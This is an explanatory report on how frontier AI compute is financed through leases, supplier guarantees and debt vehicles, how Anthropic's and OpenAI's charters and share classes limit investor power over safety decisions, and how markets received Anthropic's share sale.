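In 2026 Anthropic arranged to use more than one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, without buying them. Epoch AI traced how the deal works. Anthropic promised to lease the chips for five years. A special-purpose vehicle named AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion against that promise, from lenders led by the investment firm Apollo, and buys the racks of chips. It uses Anthropic's rent to pay the interest and repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize.

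The lenders earn different rates and have different protection against losses. A1 lenders provide $6 billion at one percentage point above US government bond yields, A2 lenders provide $24 billion at 5.75%, and B lenders provide $4.5 billion at 8.5%. If money runs short, the vehicle repays A1 and A2 lenders before B lenders. Broadcom supports only the A1 and A2 debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, Broadcom covers whatever the vehicle still owes A1 and A2 lenders, up to a reported $29 billion.

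Suppose that Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and Broadcom had the racks sold. Ignoring interest and fees, the losses would depend on the sale price:

| Racks sell for ($bn) | Broadcom pays ($bn) | A1 and A2 lenders lose ($bn) | B lenders lose ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

B lenders lose everything if the racks sell for $30 billion or less. Used chips would probably fetch less than that, especially if Anthropic had failed because demand for AI had fallen. B lenders therefore depend mainly on Anthropic paying its rent, while A1 and A2 lenders can fall back on Broadcom.

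Broadcom accepts this risk because doing so helps it sell more chips. In October 2026 it joined a larger deal, in which a new financing vehicle will buy $63 billion of equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the company's part as residual value support, a promise to cover some of the shortfall if the equipment is worth too little. The promise matches the amount of debt with first claim on the equipment. Blackstone, another investment firm, has committed money that would be repaid after that debt.

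Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Anthropic has a five-year chip lease worth $125.2 billion and could pay up to $42 billion of the rent in convertible notes instead of cash, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The new $63 billion vehicle may hold some of the same chips, so adding the two amounts could count them twice. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the contract. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. At 9%, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.

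This credit could be unavailable in an emergency. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that certain defaults could make much of its remaining rent due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay it.

### A data centre with Google behind the rent

Anthropic gets some of the buildings for its chips through Fluidstack, a company that runs data centres. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. The chips for a gigawatt require roughly three times as much debt.

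At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, lenders provided $3.2 billion to project companies owned by the developer TeraWulf. These companies own the buildings, and TeraWulf has promised to fund the buildings' completion. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent on each building when it is ready. Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

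Google's promise takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, so until then TeraWulf and its lenders bear the risk that construction fails. If Fluidstack defaulted after that, Google would have to pay up to the limits of its promise, and lenders would have to recover the rest from the building. If Anthropic defaulted, Fluidstack would still owe the rent but would have lost the income it was using to pay it.

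### What the interest rates show about lenders' trust

The Lake Mariner lenders receive 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders on the chip deal, even though Google backs the rent. Epoch AI suggests that the extra interest compensates them for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's promise. Such a promise protects lenders less if it starts late or covers only some of their losses.

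The B debt is better evidence of trust in Anthropic itself because Broadcom doesn't support it. B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 lenders. If the A2 debt is safe and B lenders would recover nothing after a default, the extra interest would compensate them for a default chance of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If they expected to recover half their money, it would compensate them for a chance of about 5% a year, or 23% over five years. Lenders also charge for bearing risk, on top of their expected losses, so their actual estimate was probably lower. This suggests they thought Anthropic would probably pay, but saw default as more than a remote possibility.

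Only 13% of the chip debt lacks Broadcom's support. Lenders might have risked more on Anthropic alone, but supported debt was cheaper, so Anthropic had little reason to find out how much more.

Lenders agreed to much of this financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, so they were relying on a forecast. The terms that Epoch AI describes concern rent, collateral, and who pays if Anthropic doesn't. None of them depends on how safely Anthropic develops its models. An accident that harmed other people would matter to these lenders if it threatened Anthropic's rent payments.

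Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The $63 billion deal, two months after its study, supports that view. But this kind of financing depends on suppliers whose promises lenders believe. Apollo (2026) announced that the AI XPV Platform should enable more than 20 gigawatts of compute by 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the first deal's prices, that would cost about $700 billion. To support the same share of the debt, Broadcom would have to promise about $600 billion, and it projects AI chip revenue of $230 billion in its 2028 financial year. Anthropic would have repaid some of the early debt by then, but lenders might still doubt that Broadcom could keep such large promises.

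### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $475 billion to the $900.9 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). All of them come from versions of one prospectus that Anthropic filed within about two weeks of each other. Anthropic left the total blank in October, so journalists added up the contracts themselves, and they didn't all include the same ones. Anthropic published its own total on November 2 and updated it on November 10.

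| Total ($bn) | Version of prospectus | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | October 26 | Cloud purchases | Kahn |
| 542–567 | October 26 | $417bn of compute deals, plus an estimate for capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| Up to 750 | October 26 | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| About 800 | October 26 | Compute commitments | Mowshowitz |
| 895.4 | November 2 | Purchases and leases | Rijo |
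| 900.9 | November 10 | Purchases and leases | EconoTimes |

Leases account for most of the range. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Adding these to the $475 billion of cloud purchases gives $796 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure. Newer contracts probably account for much of the remaining difference. Existing contracts also grew, with Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rising from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

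The $900.9 billion total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of additional Google chips that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031, which Sean notes are missing from the company's table of obligations. With them, the total would exceed $1 trillion.

The contracts also differ in how easily Anthropic could stop paying:

| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Period | Terms for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
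| Google (cloud) | At least 121.3 | April 2026 – July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 – June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Through 2029 | Either side can end the original contract on 90 days' notice |

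Anthropic therefore owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion if they deliver the capacity, even if it doesn't need it. The SpaceX amount is much less certain. Cape Fear Advisors found the 90-day cancellation term in SpaceX's prospectus, but later deals raised the total and may have different terms. Kahn reports $389.9 billion of commitments to these four suppliers, which matches the sum of their October figures only if it includes all $120.5 billion for SpaceX. So some published totals include payments that Anthropic may be able to cancel within three months.

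About half of the $900.9 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is more urgent. It is about five times what Anthropic's customers had contracted to spend, and many of them can end their contracts at short notice. SpaceX has a similar right to end its contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic could lose capacity it still wanted.

According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. If the forecasts are accurate, growth would still fall below that level about one time in ten.

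### OpenAI's commitments

Much of the evidence on OpenAI's commitments comes from its suppliers, because OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Oracle, which rents cloud capacity to OpenAI, has $638 billion of contracted future revenue. OpenAI accounts for about half of it, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. OpenAI's share is about $319 billion, more than six times its annualised revenue of $50 billion.

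OpenAI also buys much of its compute from Microsoft, so the $319 billion is a minimum for its long-term commitments. Comparing that figure with Anthropic's $900.9 billion would make OpenAI look more cautious than it may be.

### If revenue falls 30% short

Anthropic's payments for the year after September 2026 show what happens when revenue falls short of expectations but the compute bill stays the same. Suppose Anthropic expected sales to continue at their third-quarter level, bringing in $68 billion over the year, but sales were 30% lower and other costs stayed at the $18 billion estimated from its accounts.

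| | Sales as expected ($bn) | Sales 30% lower ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 48 |
| Compute payments | 71 | 71 |
| Other costs | 18 | 18 |
| Shortfall | 21 | 41 |
| Savings left after a year | 111 | 91 |

If sales were 30% lower, the shortfall would double. Anthropic could still pay, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and another $14.8 billion of unused credit. But later payments are larger, and if sales stayed 30% lower, the savings would run out around October 2028 instead of mid-2029, not counting money from the share sale.

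Anthropic could reduce the shortfall by leaving its original contract with SpaceX. If the compute bill includes that contract at its full rate of $1.25 billion a month, giving notice on the first day would save nine months of rent, or about $11 billion. Anthropic would lose the chips, however. It could also rent unused capacity to other companies, although they would pay little if demand for AI had fallen everywhere. Otherwise, like Larch, it would have to cut other costs, which include safety research.

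### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics say suppliers are inflating their sales by giving customers the money to buy from them. This could mislead investors. For example, suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in Larch, the invented AI company, and Larch spends all of it on chips that cost $40 million to make. The chipmaker reports $100 million of sales and $60 million of profit, but no cash has come in from outside the two companies. If Larch later earns money from its own customers, the chipmaker's shares in it may be worth more than $100 million. If Larch fails, the chipmaker has spent $40 million making chips in exchange for worthless shares.

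The criticism is right that supplier finance can make demand look stronger than it is, and that it concentrates risk. KSL quotes Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co, who sees a concentrated bet on two companies earning enough to support all this financing. Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. A failure at Anthropic would then reduce Broadcom's sales, make the notes it holds harder to collect and trigger its promises to lenders, all at once. Anthropic warns that Broadcom has potential conflicts of interest because it both supplies and finances Anthropic.

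But suppliers provide only part of the money that flows back to them. Amazon's investments, including the $20 billion it had promised by June, come to $33 billion, or 30% of what Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. Broadcom's notes could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion chip lease. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, other investors or lenders. In the first half of 2026, customers' payments covered its compute bills.

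The criticism fits OpenAI in 2025 better, since its revenue did not cover its costs even before counting research. Microsoft was both a large investor and its main compute supplier. OpenAI's investors also bought from it, but not very much. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft spent $303 million on purchases from OpenAI, while OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17 billion.

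Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars, and can repossess and resell a car if the buyer stops paying. This is fairly safe when buyers have their own incomes and the lender can find another buyer for the car. Chip finance is riskier if most borrowers depend on continued growth in AI, because a fall in demand for AI would cause defaults and reduce the resale value of chips at the same time.

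### Oracle's downgrade and how losses could spread

Lenders can become worried about an AI company's supplier before the AI company has missed a payment, as the case of Oracle shows. In September 2025, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned about Oracle's dependence on large commitments from a few AI companies (Cyprus Mail, 2025). In February 2026, Oracle said publicly that it was confident OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments. Oracle's shares opened higher that day but closed lower (Roytburg, 2026).

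S&P, another credit-rating agency, then cut Oracle's rating in mid-2026 from BBB to BBB-, the lowest grade above junk (debt with a substantial risk of default). S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" and said that if OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would be left with huge data centres it couldn't fill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a stronger position because they could use spare capacity for their own products.

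Oracle owes more than its borrowing alone shows. According to PPC Land, S&P also counted $260 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet started and $13 billion of other purchase commitments, mostly for power. With these included, S&P forecast that Oracle's debt would stay above four times its earnings, the limit for keeping its old rating.

OpenAI was only part of the reason for the downgrade. S&P also cited Oracle's high capital spending and "an uncertain path to profitability" (quoted in Milwaukee NNS). *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* (Ranganathan, 2026) reports that Oracle's free cash flow was already negative in the year to May 2026. The downgrade is therefore good evidence that lenders worry about Oracle's AI business, but it doesn't show what interest rate they would charge OpenAI.

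Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5% after S&P's downgrade, closer to the usual rate for junk debt, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. Each additional percentage point of interest costs Oracle $100 million a year on every $10 billion it borrows. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent to the owners of its data centres, who need that rent to repay their own lenders. Banks, insurers and investment funds could then lose money without having lent to OpenAI. Because these losses would come from long leases and dependence on one customer, they could happen even if no supplier had bought shares in OpenAI.

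Electricity companies face a similar risk when they build power plants and lines for a data centre that may close early. Wisconsin's utility regulator introduced credit requirements for data-centre operators in one electricity company's territory, and Oracle sued the regulator over them a few weeks before S&P's downgrade. Without such requirements, households and other businesses might have to pay for equipment the data centre no longer needed.

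## Charters and share classes: what power investors have over safety

A lender's power over an AI company comes from its contract, but shareholders normally have votes as well. They elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, so shareholders who think a company spends too much on safety can replace the people responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted charters (a company's basic rules) that take most of this power away from investors.

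### What directors must do and what they may do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of all such corporations must weigh the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' returns (Delaware Code, *Duties of directors*, 2024). The purpose in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

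Directors may therefore delay a profitable model because it could harm strangers, but they don't have to, and the law sets no minimum for safety spending. A board that carefully considers a delay and then releases the model has also done its duty. Either way, the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

Directors of ordinary companies can also pay for safety if they believe it will eventually benefit shareholders, and courts rarely second-guess them. Being a public benefit corporation matters most when safety would cost shareholders money even in the long run, as it can when a company is sold. Directors selling control of an ordinary company generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not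 have this duty, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026). It was the first Delaware decision on these directors' duties, and the court relied on the protection for informed and disinterested decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could probably refuse a higher bid from a buyer they expected to neglect safety.

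Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and shareholders may profit if Anthropic neglects the public. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the middle of the price range that Anthropic proposed in November, $2 million would buy about 27,000 shares, so most large funds could qualify. Someone harmed by an AI model might have a claim under other laws, but could not sue the directors for giving the public too little weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges this gap, explaining that the legal form lets directors balance these interests but makes them accountable only to shareholders.

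Under Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023), the company must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its charter separates the right to vote from the right to share in profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
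|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
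| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The founders direct their Class F share by majority vote. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow those of the Class A holders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute it, and it lasts until the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The founders' shares together make up roughly 10% of the company, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders could therefore end up with about 2% of the profits and still control most shareholder votes.

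Class N shares become ordinary voting shares if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to a pension fund, for example, the fund could vote. Its votes would fall within the 49.9% and would not weaken the founders' majority.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In 2023, when its lawyers described the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to three as time passed or as Anthropic raised certain amounts of money, so new investment could speed up investors' loss of control over the board. The Trust also receives advance notice of some major actions. Before the listing, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model,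 according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Investors also lost the right to elect their own director when Anthropic listed. Before that, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, holders of preferred shares (which investors buy in private funding rounds) elected one, and the Trust elected four. Now Class F and Class A shareholders elect all three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, so the founders can decide those elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one person not yet named for these seats.

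### If shareholders object to a delay

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds back a finished model for 90 days of further safety tests. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that boards plan for a delay of this length before each launch. If the delay cost Anthropic a tenth of a quarter's sales, it would lose about $1.7 billion, based on third-quarter sales. It would still have to pay about $18 billion for compute during the delay. Suppose shareholders then demand that the company release the model immediately.

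Unhappy shareholders could put the demand to a vote, but the founders could defeat it even if every other shareholder supported it. Amazon and Google couldn't vote on it. Replacing the board wouldn't work, because the founders control the election of three directors and the Trust elects the other four. A lawsuit would cost little to start, but it would be hard to win because the directors could point to the tests and the public benefit in the charter. The shareholders could also sell their shares, but the buyers would have no more power than they did.

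The board, however, supervises management, so a majority of directors could overrule Amodei or dismiss him. If the four directors elected by the Trust wanted to release the model, they could outvote the other three. The Trust could then replace those four with people who supported the delay, and the founders could not ordinarily stop the Trust from doing so.

Now suppose Amodei wants to release the model and Anthropic's safety researchers want the delay. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Amodei, as chief executive, and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create similar risks. In other cases, directors who wanted a delay might have to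 step in on their own initiative. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

The Trust, too, would have to act through the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions, which is true of the risk assessments that need its approval. But Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Shareholders would be equally powerless to demand more testing or less, so the structure protects a decision to hurry from investors as well as a decision to delay.

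### The case for this structure

Commercial pressure often comes from shareholders who want a quick return. If Anthropic's directors depended on those shareholders for their seats, they could lose them over a costly delay. Under the present charter, that can't happen unless the founders or the Trust agree. Anthropic also warns share buyers that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, which makes it harder for them to complain later that they weren't told.

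The protection should also outlast the founders' special share. Once that share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*. A hostile buyer would then need to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the directors, and the Trust could still elect four of them.

Investors may pay less for shares when they have to give up this much control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some would discount the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit duties. But founders of technology companies often keep control when their companies list. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Investors are used to buying shares with weak voting rights, though usually from founders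 who promise them high returns.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

The Trust is less secure than its power over the board suggests. Its 2023 design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call this a "kill switch" and argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that it reassures investors but makes the Trust less able to carry out its mission.

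After the listing, the founders and employees matter most. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees' Class E shares, which carry votes on specified protections, appear to be part of what makes this possible. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) earlier relayed a report that employees would break ties on some corporate issues.

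Giving employees a say could help safety, since they know more about the models than outside shareholders do and many joined because of Anthropic's mission. But they receive much of their pay in shares, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them money. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, which keeps rivals' staff from voting but doesn't reduce this conflict of interest. The founders have a similar conflict, since each founder's Class A stake is worth about $18 billion at $74 a share, although most of it is pledged to other people.

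Outside shareholders would struggle to defend the Trust. To enforce the Trust's founding agreement in court, an investor or group of investors must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Such a stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The company, the trustees and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, but the company and the founders might be the ones who broke it.

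An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised similar doubts before Anthropic published the agreement. It noted that two trustees with expertise in AI safety, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left. The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They may judge evidence well but would probably need help to question a technical safety assessment. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning shares.

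The Trust also has to use its power to elect a majority of the board. In early October 2026, one of its four seats had been vacant since May, leaving it without a majority. The Trust had elected three of the sitting directors and shareholders had elected the other three. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tie.

### Investors' power without votes

An investor without a vote can still threaten not to buy shares in the next funding round. This threat is weak while Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised, and a shareholder who sells to another investor takes none of that money out of the company. The threat would be much stronger in a few years if sales stopped growing and the largest compute bills came due. Anthropic would then need more money from investors, who could demand lower safety spending or a quick model release in return.

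Some investors' funding already comes with written conditions. Google can attach revenue targets to part of its funding for Anthropic. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety tests and missed those targets as a result, Google would no longer owe that money and could decline to provide it, without objecting to the tests or even knowing about them. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would put the money at risk.

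According to Fried and Reiter, critics usually fear that bodies such as the Trust will do too little, because the company needs investors, business partners, founders and staff who hold shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen, but they worry more that such bodies will do too much. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Its owner, Unilever, had agreed that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced an end to sales through its Israeli licensee. This harmed investors, because Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

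Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI. Two cases are too few to show how often such arrangements fail, and an ice cream company is a poor guide to how they would work at a company developing dangerous technology. OpenAI's case is more relevant because its directors had more formal power over investors than Anthropic's Trust does.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. In 2019 it created a company under the charity's control to raise money from investors. The company capped their profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the charity would get anything above that. Microsoft became the largest investor, but neither it nor anyone else could vote out the charity's directors.

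On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and investors could not vote to reverse the decision. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Many also had a financial reason, since they had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

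The board still had formal authority, but it risked overseeing a company without staff. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The evidence is mixed for the common account of these events as a fight between safety and profit. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors' view of OpenAI's mission was at least part of the reason. The case is better evidence that a board can have every legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last if employees can leave together and a rich partner is ready to hire them.

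Anthropic's directors could face the same problem. If they dismissed Amodei over safety, employees might follow him to a competitor. Those employees would lose their Class E shares, but the shares have no financial value. Some safety researchers might also leave, as several of OpenAI's did after Altman returned.

### Money with conditions, and the 2025 restructuring

Investors had more success when they put conditions on new money, which they could do without a seat on the board. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

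OpenAI first proposed a new company that the charity would no longer control. Unlike investors, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged a deal that gave away too much of the charity's control or property, because they oversee charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in charge.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was a compromise. Investors got ordinary shares without a cap on their profits. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

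This committee has a clearer right to stop a model than Anthropic's Trust does. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" there. OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the business's board without a vote. But in ordinary cases, the chief executive or a chosen deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

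Courts have given outsiders less leverage so far. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued the company and lost before a federal jury in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

State officials could bargain with OpenAI because it had started as a charity. Anthropic did not start as one, so its founders could change its structure without the same kind of permission. They would still need agreement from several groups within that structure, which Stokel-Walker describes as very difficult to get. OpenAI's history suggests that such agreement becomes easier to get when billions of dollars depend on it.

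### Power on paper and in practice

A charter is good evidence of what people cannot do. For example, Anthropic's public shareholders cannot remove its directors or force it to release a model, and OpenAI's investors cannot elect directors. But it is much weaker evidence of how the people with power will use it. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about twenty years, so someone who read their agreement in 2020 could hardly have predicted the dispute of 2021.

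Decisions in costly cases would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them, and Aprill points out that AI companies don't have to disclose much about how they govern themselves. Even when Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run in November 2026, the announcement came from Amodei, so outsiders could not tell whether the board or the Trust would have insisted on it. Sharma proposes that companies name the people who can override a pause and make them record their reasons before the release. If companies published those records, investors and the public could see who asked for a delay and who refused it.

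## Market events: whether trust changed access to money

When a company delays a model for safety reasons, the change in its share price may show what investors think of the decision, though the price would probably have moved that day anyway. An event study tries to isolate the effect of the news by comparing the share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news.

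### How an event study works

A share's return is the percentage change in its price, plus any dividend. Researchers usually estimate the expected return from several months of earlier trading, which show how closely the share follows the wider market:

expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here a is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and b is how many percentage points the share typically moves for each point the market moves. Suppose Larch, the invented AI company, is publicly listed, with a = 0 and b = 1.5. On the day it postpones a model for safety tests, the market rises 2% and Larch's shares fall 1%. Their expected return is 3% (1.5 × 2%), so their abnormal return is −4%.

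Larch's shares also move on days without news. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, they will be at least 4 points from zero on about 18% of ordinary days. Researchers therefore average the abnormal returns from many similar events. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so 36 postponements would reduce it from 3 points to 0.5. An average abnormal return of −2% would then be hard to explain by chance.

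Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) used this method in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*. Across 66 security breaches, companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. A breach can reduce customers' trust in a company, so this result gives a rough idea of how large an effect to look for.

Frontier AI developers offer much less data. OpenAI is still private. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai have traded only since January 2026, shares in SpaceX since June and shares in Anthropic since November 19. Alphabet has been listed since 2004, but its share price depends on so many other businesses that a safety announcement from Google DeepMind might barely move it. The evidence on trust therefore comes mainly from individual events.

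A single abnormal return could result from chance or from other news on the same day. It also measures only the reaction to news investors didn't expect. If they had already guessed that Larch would postpone its model, the price would have fallen earlier and the announcement might have no effect. A fall also doesn't show what investors were thinking. They might consider the tests a waste of time, or take the postponement as a sign that the model is dangerous.

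Share prices are also indirect evidence about access to money. A low price hurts a company only when it sells new shares or pays employees in shares they no longer find attractive.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's listing is more direct evidence, because the company sold new shares. On November 17, 2026, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. It set the final price at $83 the next day.

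News reports put the proceeds at about $81 billion, which doesn't fit the 825 million shares in the November 17 prospectus. At $83 each, those shares would have raised only $68.5 billion. The explanation is that Anthropic enlarged the sale when it set the price. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and its existing holders were selling 980 million shares, which gives $81.3 billion. The banks managing the sale also had an option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price, and they used all of it within two days. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) gave final totals that also included a private sale to business partners:

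| | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned on November 17 | 825 | 68.5 |
| Public sale as priced on November 18 | 980 | 81.3 |
| Public sale including the banks' option | 1,127 | 93.5 |
| Private sale to partners | 313 | 26.0 |
| Public and private sales together | 1,440 | 119.5 |

About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders, so Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees. If sales stayed flat, the new money would make its savings last until about the end of 2030 instead of the middle of 2029.

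Most of the increase over the original plan came from selling more shares. At $74, the middle of the proposed range, 825 million shares would have raised $61 billion. The higher price added about $7 billion to that, and the extra shares in the public sale added $25 billion.

Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that orders had reached almost seven times the number of shares on offer by the Sunday before the sale. This probably exaggerates demand, since investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares while other AI shares were falling. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, had lost 13% since early October.

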